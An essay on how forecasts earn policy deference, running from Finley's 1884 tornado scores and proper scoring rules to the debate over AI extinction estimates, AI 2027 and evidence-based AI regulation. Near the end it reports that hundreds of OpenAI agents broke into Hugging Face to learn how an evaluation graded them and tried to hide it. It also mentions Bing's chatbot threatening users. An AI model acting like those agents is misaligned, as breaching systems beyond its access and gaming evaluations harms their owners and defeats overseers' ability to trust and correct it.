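# What track record a young forecasting discipline needs before policy should defer to it

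## Accuracy, skill and deference

Governments act on forecasts in many fields. Mayors evacuate coastal towns when a weather service forecasts a hurricane, and treasuries use population projections to plan pensions. Climate projections influence sea walls and emissions law, while officials treat earthquake predictions cautiously. Researchers, companies and forecasting platforms now publish estimates of when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will gain particular abilities and of the harm they may do, and governments have to decide how much weight to give these estimates.

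Officials who have to act on a forecast can seldom check it. A mayor cannot rerun a model of the atmosphere, and a minister who reads that some AI capability will probably arrive within three years is worse off, since there is no agreed model to rerun. The natural basis for deciding whether to act is the forecaster's track record, meaning the full set of past forecasts, including misses, compared with what happened. But a record can look excellent when the forecasts are worth little, or poor when they contain real knowledge. The record of a set of tornado forecasts from 1884 was misleading in both ways, and much of the vocabulary for judging forecasts grew out of the argument over them.

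### Three degrees of deference

Policy deference means acting on a forecast because of its source, without redoing the analysis. In its weakest form, the forecast only informs a decision. For example, a reservoir manager considers a seasonal rainfall outlook alongside the water level and last year's demand, then decides for herself.

At the next degree of deference, the forecast triggers an action prepared beforehand. On 20 March 1948 a tornado struck Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma without warning, and the commanding general told two weather officers, E. J. Fawbush and R. C. Miller, to find out whether such storms could be forecast. Five days later they forecast another tornado for that night. It came, did $6 million of damage and hurt nobody. *The Birth and Early Years of the Storm Prediction Center* (Corfidi, 1999) credits the lack of injuries at least in part to preparation.

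At the strongest degree of deference, the forecast determines the decision. For example, if a law ties the pension age to the official projection of life expectancy, a new projection changes the age without a vote.

The degrees of deference differ in how much can keep a bad forecast from causing a bad result. The reservoir manager can set the outlook aside if other evidence outweighs it. With a trigger, the only safeguards are the choice of threshold and the prepared plan, and the pension law has none. It seems reasonable to ask more of a track record as deference deepens, but the stakes also matter, and a cheap precaution may deserve a trigger even on thin evidence.

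### Finley's tornadoes

In 1884 the US Army Signal Corps ran the national weather service. Twice a day that spring, one of its sergeants, John Finley, used surface weather maps to declare conditions in each of 18 districts favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. He counted a "favourable" forecast as correct if at least one funnel cloud appeared clearly inside the district during the forecast period. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the three months of results into one table.

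| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley correctly forecast 28 tornadoes and 2,680 cases of no tornado, so he was right in 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts. He published percentages of this kind in July 1884, and within two months the geologist G. K. Gilbert had noticed the problem, which is that tornadoes are rare. Someone who forecast "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 98.2% of the time, with 51 errors compared with Finley's 95.

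In the article, which Halbert (2021), in *Library Series*, reproduces, Gilbert praised Finley's progress before pointing out the fallacy of treating a rare event and its absence as equally hard to predict. He first excluded the 2,680 easy cases and calculated the share of all tornadoes forecast or observed that Finley had got right, which is 28/123, or 0.228. Then he subtracted the hits expected by chance. Someone who issues 100 tornado warnings at random over 2,803 occasions, 51 of which bring tornadoes, can expect 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 hits. Subtracting these from both the numerator and the denominator gives 0.216. Gilbert attributed the surplus over chance to skill, and forecasters still use the word in that sense.

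The philosopher and logician C. S. Peirce's reply, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, treats Finley's predictions as if an infallible forecaster had made some and a random one the rest. The infallible forecaster's share that would reproduce Finley's table is the proportion of tornadoes he predicted minus the proportion of occasions without a tornado on which he predicted one: 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523. In December the mathematician M. H. Doolittle offered the Philosophical Society of Washington a third measure, which came to 0.142. Four years later he corrected Finley's own percentage for chance and got 0.355, adding that he did not claim any scientific value for the result.

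The same season of forecasts scores 0.97, 0.52, 0.36, 0.22 or 0.14, depending on the measure. All five scores are calculated correctly, but the measures weight errors differently. If Finley had issued 200 more warnings, all of them false, Peirce's score would have fallen only from 0.52 to 0.45, because 200 is small compared with the 2,752 occasions without a tornado. Gilbert's would have fallen from 0.22 to 0.07. An official worried about missed tornadoes and one worried about false alarms could therefore each cite a defensible score.

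Finley had some skill, whichever measure is used. He had 28 hits, where chance would give about two. A tornado followed 28% of his "tornado" forecasts and under 1% of his "no tornado" forecasts. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, found that the odds of a warning were 45 times as high when a tornado came as when none did. Luck is unlikely to explain so large a gap, even though neighbouring districts on the same day are hardly independent cases. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, misreads the figure as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit, when 72 of the 100 tornado forecasts were false alarms.

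Percentage correct can also rise when a forecaster discards good warnings, which matters for anyone whose job depends on the score. Finley forecast about twice as many tornadoes as observers reported. Stephenson points out that he could have removed this bias by tossing a coin for each warning and keeping the warning only if the coin landed heads. Roughly 14 hits and 37 false alarms would remain, and the share correct would rise to 97.4%, even though he would have discarded about half of his correct warnings.

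The Signal Corps settled the matter by judging the consequences of the forecasts rather than by any of these measures. It banned the word "tornado" from its forecasts, and after 1886 the public no longer saw Finley's predictions. Corfidi reports that the chief signal officer believed the fear the predictions caused would eventually do more harm than the storms. No verification score could have confirmed or refuted that belief. Stephenson points out that forecasts with significant skill need not be valuable to any particular user, and forecasts can also be valuable without it. Nichols, one of the later contributors Murphy discusses, argued in 1890 that the more important the event, the smaller the probability that justifies a warning.

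### Scoring probabilities

Nichols was already asking for forecasts that stated how likely the event was, which Finley's yes-or-no format did not allow. A single probability forecast is rarely right or wrong outright, so a track record needs another kind of score. It also needs resolved forecasts, meaning ones whose outcome is known.

The standard score comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. For n resolved forecasts with stated probabilities p, and outcomes y that equal 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not,

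Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

Zero is perfect and lower is better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his own figures run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones. The main rival is the logarithmic score:

Logarithmic score = (1/n) × Σ ln(probability given to what happened)

Here zero is again perfect, and worse forecasts go further below it. (Many statisticians put a minus sign in front, so that the score becomes a penalty.) For a single forecast the two scores give:

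| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Logarithmic, event happens | Brier, event fails | Logarithmic, event fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.09 | −0.36 | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | −0.11 | 0.81 | −2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −4.61 |

The rules differ in the last two columns. If a forecaster goes from 90% to 99% and the event doesn't happen, the penalty rises only a little under Brier's rule but doubles under the logarithmic one. A forecaster who was certain of an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 1 and a logarithmic score of minus infinity. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), which used five such rules as rewards to train language models to forecast, describes the logarithmic score as more sensitive at low probabilities and Brier's as varying more smoothly across the range.

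The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster ranks higher. Suppose one forecaster gives 99% to each of ten events, another gives 70%, and nine of the ten happen. The bold forecaster has the better Brier score (0.098 against 0.130), but the cautious one has the better logarithmic score (−0.44 against −0.47). Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that such disagreements between imperfect forecasters can persist no matter how much data comes in, so whoever picks the score should consider how it will be used. Of the two best-known public forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

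Both scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster who wants the best expected score can do no better than state his or her true belief. The proof for Brier's takes a line. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance and wonders what to announce. The expected penalty for announcing p is

0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21

The 0.21 comes from the uncertainty in the weather, and the forecaster cannot reduce it. The squared term vanishes only at p = 0.7. Announcing 90% raises the expected penalty to 0.25, and announcing certainty raises it to 0.30. The linear score instead rewards the forecaster with the probability placed on the outcome that occurs. Under that rule, an honest 70% averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while a false claim of certainty averages 0.70. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) gives the linear score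 as an improper rule because it rewards forecasters for exaggerating whatever they think most likely.

Brier's aim in 1950 was to stop forecasters from "playing the system". A proper score removes the incentive for forecasters who care about their average score, because they can expect to do best by reporting the probabilities they believe. Forecasters who are rewarded with attention, funding or a place at the top of one year's league table may still gain by reporting something else.

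A score means little until one knows how hard the questions were. A Brier score of 0.02 would be dismal for tornadoes in a given district and superb for coin tosses. Hence the baseline, a simple rule that a forecast must beat, such as the long-run frequency, no change, or the continued trend. Skill is the improvement over it:

Skill score = (forecast's score − baseline's score) / (perfect score − baseline's score)

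A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast no better than the baseline has a skill of 0, and anything worse is negative. Brier worked through ten actual rain forecasts, which scored 0.095 on the modern scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21. Against that baseline, the skill is (0.095 − 0.21)/(0 − 0.21) = 0.55. The baseline is hard to beat because nobody knew beforehand that it would rain three times. If past climate had suggested 20%, the constant forecast would have scored 0.22, and the forecaster would rightly have earned slightly more credit for recognising a wet spell.

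The choice of baseline can change the sign of a skill score as well as its size. With Finley's percentage correct, the formula gives a skill of +0.36 against random guessing and −0.86 against the rule "never a tornado". People who forecast AI must also choose a baseline, but they lack the century of climate records that weather forecasters can draw on. A forecast of rapid progress may look excellent compared with "no change" but ordinary if the baseline is a continued trend.

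Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although the gain from gaming the Brier skill score fades as independent forecasts accumulate. The World Meteorological Organization's WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research adds that the Brier skill score is unstable on small samples, and that rarer events need larger samples. Both problems affect a young discipline that forecasts rare events, because it has few forecasts to score.

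### Calibration and telling cases apart

A good Brier score depends on both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as forecast, so that those given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. When a forecaster can tell cases apart, events happen at different rates after different forecasts.

The German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen showed how much information forecasts carried by tabulating the weather that followed forecasts of "warm" and "cold" in Hamburg in the summer of 1883. When forecasts were made a month ahead, cold weather followed "warm" forecasts 50% of the time and "cold" forecasts 54% of the time, so the forecasts carried almost no information. For daily forecasts, the figures were 8% and 95%.

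Calibration and discrimination can each exist without the other. A forecaster who always gave every district a 1.8% chance of a tornado would have been perfectly calibrated in the spring of 1884, but would not have helped anyone decide where to take shelter. The forecasters in Brier's longer series of 85 rain forecasts could tell wet periods from dry ones but were overconfident. Rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, but it fell only about half the time when they gave it a probability of 80% or more.

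That second fault is much easier to repair, and Finley's table shows how much the repair can help. Read as probabilities of 1 and 0, his forecasts have a Brier score of 0.034, about twice as bad as the 0.018 for a constant forecast of 1.8%. Replacing "tornado" with 28% and "no tornado" with 0.9%, the frequencies of tornadoes that actually followed each forecast, lowers the score to 0.015. That beats the constant forecast, with a skill of 0.14. (This is the same number Doolittle got, and Murphy identifies Doolittle's measure as the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes.) Finley's knowledge of tornadoes is the same in both versions. But the repair uses frequencies from the season it is scored on, so a fair test would apply the 28% to the next spring's forecasts.

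An official can correct forecasts that discriminate well but are poorly calibrated, provided the track record is large enough to estimate the correction. Forecasts with no discrimination give the official no information beyond the base rate, even if they are well calibrated.

### Projections, hindcasts and tests fixed in advance

All of this assumes a forecast that can fail. Failure is harder to establish for a projection, because it is conditional on stated assumptions, such as future emissions or birth rates. CPUC's *reference sheet of climate adaptation terms*, from the California utilities regulator, defines a climate prediction as an estimate of what will actually happen from a particular starting state, and a projection as the simulated response to a scenario. If emissions differ from the scenario, a wrong temperature may not reflect an error in the climate model. Similarly, a claim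 that AI systems will reach some level by 2030 if spending on computing keeps growing at its present rate can be scored only after checking whether spending did so. Producers of projections can always blame a miss on the condition. Users tend to ignore the condition anyway. According to the World Bank's climate glossary, a projection becomes a prediction once somebody calls it "most likely", and it is then fair to score it as a prediction.

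A hindcast, also called a backtest, tests a forecasting method on events that have already happened. H. A. Hazen, another of Finley's critics, suggested something close to this in 1892. He proposed giving a forecaster the old weather maps and current methods to see whether he could improve on the forecasts he made at the time. Hindcasts produce many results quickly, which is attractive to a field with few resolved forecasts. But the forecaster may remember the storm, and the people who built the method have probably already shaped it to fit past storms. A good hindcast is therefore weaker evidence than an equally good run of real forecasts.

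A prospective test fixes the forecasts, the data and the scoring rules before the outcomes occur. Finley issued his forecasts ahead of the weather, but he did not fix the data or the scoring rules. By his own account, the tornado reports were incomplete when he wrote, and the choice of score was so open that every critic proposed a new one after seeing the results. The closest thing to a proper retest came when G. E. Curtis applied Gilbert's ratio, which was already in print, district by district to Finley's forecasts for June 1885. The ratio was 0.14, compared with 0.22 for the season Gilbert had used to devise it. One month of tornadoes is too little data to tell whether the drop was real.

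## The case for demanding a scored record first

Finley's critics could argue about his skill because they had 2,803 forecasts to compare with the weather. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction have no such record, yet people cite them when they argue for laws. In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton University, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on these estimates. The essay appeared in the newsletter now called *AI as Normal Technology*.

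Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit freedom "based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A government that restricts people because of a probability has to explain that probability to them, and the explanation has to come from the forecaster. Someone who publishes odds for a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because people are free to ignore them. Their example is a restriction on open models, which anyone can download and modify. It would harm people who benefit from such models, many of whom do not share the fear behind the rule. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to scholars or companies using the same estimates for their own purposes.

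### Reference class, theory or record

On their account, a forecaster can persuade a sceptic by counting similar past events, by deriving the probability from a theory that both accept, or by pointing to a track record. So they demand a scored record only when the first two kinds of support are missing.

Insurers estimate a driver's accident risk from the accidents of similar drivers, known as the reference class. Choosing a different set of drivers might move the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For the risk of extinction from AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and those are the main unknowns. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that personal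 degrees of belief face the same problem, and the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against extinction estimates, takes up his point. Someone who states such a belief still has to decide what kind of event this is, and "new technology going wrong" suggests a different number from "species-level catastrophe".

The scope of this objection is less clear. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. They quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who observed that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but could also count as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from an international agreement. Trained forecasters have done well on such political questions. Extinction by AI is probably much less like past events, but the essay offers no way to tell when an event is too unlike them to forecast.

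Theory can sometimes substitute for a record of past events, and asteroid risk is the best example. No recorded impact has wiped out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relation between energy and frequency to extrapolate to the rare large ones. Data from nuclear tests then help to estimate how large an impact must be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Together, these methods give a usable probability without any track record of forecasting catastrophes. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assume that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a brain, and then to assume how much computation a brain performs. Both assumptions are less certain than any step in the asteroid calculation, and neither bears on whether people would lose control of the system.

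The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's record. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it, because skill at forecasting elections isn't evidence of skill at forecasting alien landings. The Cosmos Institute makes the same point about superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments. They showed their calibration on short-range questions with a history of similar cases, and there are no such questions about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also calculate that no record of realistic length would expose a forecaster who inflates very small probabilities.

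### The spread of estimates and its direction

The estimates themselves differ enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to change one another's minds. Narayanan and Kapoor, who call it the best-executed exercise of its kind, cite these estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100:

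| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | too close to zero to read off the chart | 0.38% | 1% |

The top of the experts' middle range and the bottom of the superforecasters' differ by a factor of at least 100. In their written rationales, participants mostly speculated, much as anyone else would, about how AI might take over critical systems or why it might leave people alone. They did not explain the gap with better data or models.

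A gap this large matters because the probability is multiplied by the number of lives at stake. With eight billion people alive, a 1% risk of extinction corresponds to 80 million expected deaths and a 0.01% risk to 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that even a 1% estimate, used in a cost-benefit calculation, could justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. If some participants also count everyone who might ever be born, the calculation can favour almost any restriction at almost any probability.

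People who want a scored record first also suspect that estimates of AI risk are biased upwards. Those who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and believing in its power makes disaster easier to imagine. In the AI safety community, a high estimate of doom can signal commitment to the cause. Forecasting also attracts many people already worried about existential risk. The tournament changed few minds, so its results probably depended heavily on what participants believed beforehand. Averaging researchers' survey answers would not remove this bias, because averaging cancels errors only when people err in different directions.

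These suspicions are reasonable, but nobody has measured the size of the effect. AI researchers also have motives to play down the dangers of their own work. The superforecasters, whose community Narayanan and Kapoor suspect of leaning towards worry, gave much lower estimates than the AI experts. Narayanan and Kapoor mention reasons to expect underestimates, but call them less persuasive and set them aside.

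One of the essay's arguments about bias is weaker than it looks. Because the logarithmic score severely penalizes anyone who gives too low a probability to an event that happens, Narayanan and Kapoor say that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of their range. Suppose the forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. Reporting the average, about 0.5%, gives the best expected score, as Narayanan and Kapoor in effect acknowledge in a footnote. That is fifty times the lower figure, but it is also the right number for calculating expected harm.

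### Milestones and the AI 2027 model

Narayanan and Kapoor accept some forecasting of AI. Milestones, such as a score on a test of some ability or a measurable economic effect, occur often enough for forecasters to build a record. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that someone who has predicted past milestones well will probably do well on later ones. They would also ask for less justification for milder policies, such as preparing for economic disruption.

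However, the milestones that are easiest to score may reveal little about the world. In 2024 more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus collectively gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, which the question defined by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that this forecast, taken at face value, would make the safe transition to such machines a global priority. They agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy, since exam results do not even show whether AI can replace workers. They would prefer forecasts of how AI changes people's work, or of military spending on AI, although such outcomes are harder to define.

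Some of their opponents share the worry about benchmarks. Kapoor wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025) with members of the team behind AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a rapid path to superhuman AI. They agreed that AI systems would probably reach the top scores on existing benchmarks by 2028, but would keep failing at routine real-world tasks through at least 2029.

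AI 2027 also came with a numerical model of when AI would become a superhuman programmer, and critics complained that the model made the forecasters' intuitions look like measurements. The model used data from METR, an independent evaluator, on the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Most of these were software tasks with answers a computer could check, so a trend in them may not hold for other work, or even for messier programming.

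The forecast also depends heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. In one version of the original model, each doubling of task length took 10% less time than the one before, so all the doublings together take only ten times as long as the first. If the first takes five months, the modelled task length becomes infinite after 50 months, however short it is today.

Suppose the target is a 1,000-hour task. A system that starts with one-hour tasks needs about ten doublings, which take 33 months. A system that starts with one-minute tasks needs about 16, which take 41 months. The second system arrives only eight months later, whereas a constant doubling time of five months would put it 30 months behind. If doublings speed up, as assumed here, today's measurements have surprisingly little influence on the forecast date. The asteroid calculation also extrapolates, but from a relation that thousands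 of impacts support. Critics can at least find and change the assumption in a written model, which they cannot do with a bare number.

### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor scrutinise high estimates more than low ones because they place the burden of proof on advocates of restricting AI. Those advocates rely on high estimates, so they must defend those estimates, including against the charge of upward bias. Low estimates would need the same scrutiny if people ever used them to justify restrictions.

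One objection is that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low, so a government that does nothing is also gambling. The 2024 essay is open to this objection because it asserts that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That claim concerns the same unprecedented event and has no reference class, tested theory or track record behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons for it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a long essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that restrictions would leave many products dependent on a few models with the same flaws, much as computer worms once spread through machines that all ran Windows, and would confine safety research to a few companies. These reasons are sensible, but they fall well short of the standard that the pair apply to estimates of doom. The 2025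 essay also concedes that the effects of every policy, including inaction, are uncertain even in direction.

The objection leaves only the principle that whoever wants to restrict others owes them a justification, whether or not the risk is low. But a company that releases a dangerous system also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and they might reasonably reject that too. The principle therefore settles the matter only for someone who already thinks a legal restriction needs more justification than a risk imposed without consent.

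Narayanan and Kapoor's practical answer is to choose policies that do not depend on the number. Their 2025 essay recommends measures that would help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions prove wrong. It favours resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover, through steps such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and stronger defences against cyberattacks. It also asks governments to fund research and monitoring to reduce the uncertainty. But one group of recommendations fails the essay's own test. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to cautiously encourage competition and open releases, while admitting that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. That advice makes sense only if one thinks such an AI is unlikely, or distant enough to leave time to change course. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, disputes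 that "speculative" risks can be set apart and given low priority in this way.

Both sides also face the problem that even a trustworthy probability of extinction would not show how much a particular law would reduce it. For asteroids, researchers can estimate the risk without intervention and then how much a deflection mission would change it. Climate researchers can compare a policy with continued emissions. AI has no equally clear baseline, because companies already work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them, and forecasters may be assuming quite different amounts of safety work.

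### How far the position has moved

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warned policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction" and again recommended resilience. Their later essays leave more room for early intervention. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) accepts that precaution can be warranted, but asks for stronger justification the more a measure anticipates harms not yet demonstrated, burdens people not directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. By this standard, voluntary pre-release testing of models is a mild intervention and licensing them is a severe one. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity arrives, such as self-improving AI, and said people should take that possibility seriously.

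The largest change came after hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cyberattacks. They now think the evidence justifies urgent action on cybersecurity, but are still unsure whether AI will favour attackers over defenders. Observed incidents changed their minds, but they have not been persuaded by extinction probabilities and still prefer defences against specific dangers.

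Waiting for incidents is safe only if the early ones are small. Kapoor and Narayanan believe they will be, and call this the continuity hypothesis. They point out that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding what they did and far from able to do serious harm. That supports the hypothesis, but the hypothesis is also a forecast. Much of their case depends on it, and a few months of incidents are a short record for a claim that important.

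## The case for using forecasts before the record is long

Like many others, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on a forecast that nobody has scored. Gleditsch argues in *One without the Other?* that anyone who recommends a policy is predicting its consequences. A finance minister expects some result whether she cuts a tax or leaves it alone.

Advocates make two separate arguments for governments using AI forecasts now. The first, which builds on Gleditsch's point, is that if officials cannot avoid guessing, they should prefer a numerical guess, which other people can check and revise, to one they keep in their heads. The second, which would hold even if nobody had published a forecast, is that a government that insists on strong evidence of harm may have to wait until the harm happens.

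### Putting numbers on guesses

Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), pointing out that they were forecasting too. They had written that restricting AI development would increase existential risk, and she asked by how much. They had also recommended policies that suit a range of risk estimates, and she asked what range.

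Words such as "negligible" mean different things to different people. Hickman cites an exercise in which Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, asked 23 NATO officers what such terms meant. She concludes that vague wording hampers any discussion of what people expect.

One of Hickman's examples shows the benefit of numbers better than she intended, because its numbers are inconsistent. A sceptic puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, and gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack that also shuts down the US power grid for a day. Hickman supposes that if the attack happened, the sceptic might raise the estimate to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of the attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's starting figure. Either that figure is too low or the planned update is too large.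 Consistent numbers can still be wrong, but anyone can find this error without waiting for a catastrophe. Nobody could have found it if the sceptic had said "negligible" and later "more worrying".

Hickman accepts that AI catastrophe has no clear reference class but thinks forecasting still helps. She compares it with nuclear escalation, where the record consists of several close calls and one war in which a country used nuclear weapons. James Acton, writing for Metaculus, likened forecasting nuclear escalation to predicting a present-day US presidential election from the results before 1804. He still saw value in asking how the odds would change if, say, Ukraine tried to retake Crimea. An official can learn from the answers which events to watch for, even if nobody knows the overall level of risk.

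Her main case is a Metaculus question from 11 December 2021 on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, so each day's forecast now has a Brier score.

| Date | Metaculus forecast | What others were saying | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2021 | 34% | *Foreign Policy*: Moscow "probably won't move" | 0.44 |
| 28 January 2022 | 45% | President Biden: a "distinct possibility" | 0.30 |
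| 11 February 2022 | 70% | Al Jazeera, two days earlier: Russia "will not invade" | 0.09 |

A forecaster who always said 50% would have scored 0.25, so the crowd did worse than that on the first two dates. Its December forecast amounted to "probably not", which was also *Foreign Policy*'s view. But readers could see from the numbers, and not from the headlines, that the danger had doubled in two months. Officials could also see in December that "probably not" meant about one chance in three, which is a high risk for a war. Still, nobody can tell from a single war whether 34% was the right figure, and Hickman chose the example knowing how it ended. A track record would need to cover all the platform's questions about wars, including wars that didn't happen.

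Hickman also argues that stated forecasts put reputations at stake. If the pace of AI progress keeps surprising someone, she says, people should hesitate to believe that person's claim that AI is all hype. This requires forecasters to give probabilities, and some of the most prominent do not. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines the AI company Anthropic's forecast of roughly human-level AI by that date. Some of the company's statements, such as "we expect", sound like a probability above 50%, but others are unclear. If the date passes without such a system, the company can say it meant only that this was a serious possibility.

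### The AI Futures Project's best guesses

The AI Futures Project makes a similar case for its *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to the numerical model published with its AI 2027 scenario. The project warns that nobody should trust the model completely and that many of its parameters are intuitive guesses. But it argues that its forecasters would be weighing the same considerations anyway, "implicitly and all in our head", and that a written model at least puts their reasoning in the open.

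The scenario has the same purpose. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the team wanted to give people something concrete to disagree with and build on. But every added detail makes the whole story less likely. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the scenario's AI systems develop.

Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have solved the problem, because the resulting story would be too uneventful. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary. Each month will most likely be ordinary, but the chance of at least one extraordinary month in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%. A story built from the most likely months would therefore leave out something that will probably happen. Readers may also mistake a vivid story for a probable one. *A Better Crystal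 Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) recommends using scenarios and probability forecasts together.

Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament might give different numbers if it were run again. Hickman calls this "a feature, not a bug", since forecasts ought to change as evidence comes in. Whether it is a strength depends on why the forecasts change. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project reported that its median date for the full automation of coding had shifted by roughly three to five years, and that improvements to the model had contributed more to the change than new evidence. Finding and fixing such flaws is a good reason to publish a model. But a government that had tied a law to the earlier date would have seen it slip by years, mostly because of revisions to the model.

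Newspapers can misreport even a clearly stated forecast. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes several of them for comparing the project's old most likely year with its new median, the date by which it thought the event had a 50% chance of having happened. The two can differ by years. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, had a median of 2028 for human-level AI when the scenario came out and 2030 by November 2025. His median had moved by two years, but anyone counting from the year in the scenario's title would get three.

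The forecasters had also never settled whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. They admitted this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and said that some of them had assumed no slowdown. Their dates now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so the dates are projections based on that assumption rather than forecasts of what will happen.

A well-stated guess is worth considering, but it is hard to see why policymakers should defer to it. Writing a guess as a number doesn't make its source more reliable. A reader who changes a parameter in the model is reworking the forecast rather than deferring to it. Hickman does not ask for deference. She takes no position on what governments should do about AI, and thinks policymakers should care less about the exact spread of extinction estimates than about the events that might lead to a catastrophe.

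Her argument does have some force against officials who dismiss the forecasts, because they rely instead on their own estimates, which usually have no record either and can't be inspected by anyone else.

### What waiting costs

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, and said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from such models. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in response that the existing evidence is a biased sample of the dangers (*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025).

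Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft launched a chatbot for its Bing search engine in February 2023, users found that it sometimes threatened them, and the company never published a report on the causes. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure. They can easily catch a language model insulting a group of people and train it to stop, but subtler prejudice in its associations is harder to find. And a technology can work well until its first disaster. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart during launch in 1986. Nine good flights are weak evidence of safety, because a craft with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on every launch would survive nine launches 39% of the time.

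A strict standard of proof can also block the evidence needed to meet it. If a government can demand information from companies only after someone has shown harm, and the companies hold the information that would show it, the government will wait indefinitely. Companies also have good reason not to collect such information. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that warns firms that an engineer's email about a design fault may later help the other side in court.

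Casper and colleagues therefore separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Ignorance is a reason to require labels, because they produce information, though it can also be a good reason to postpone a ban. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures for AI, including registering advanced systems with the government, having outsiders assess their risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had nine of these fully in force in February 2025, and the United Kingdom had one.

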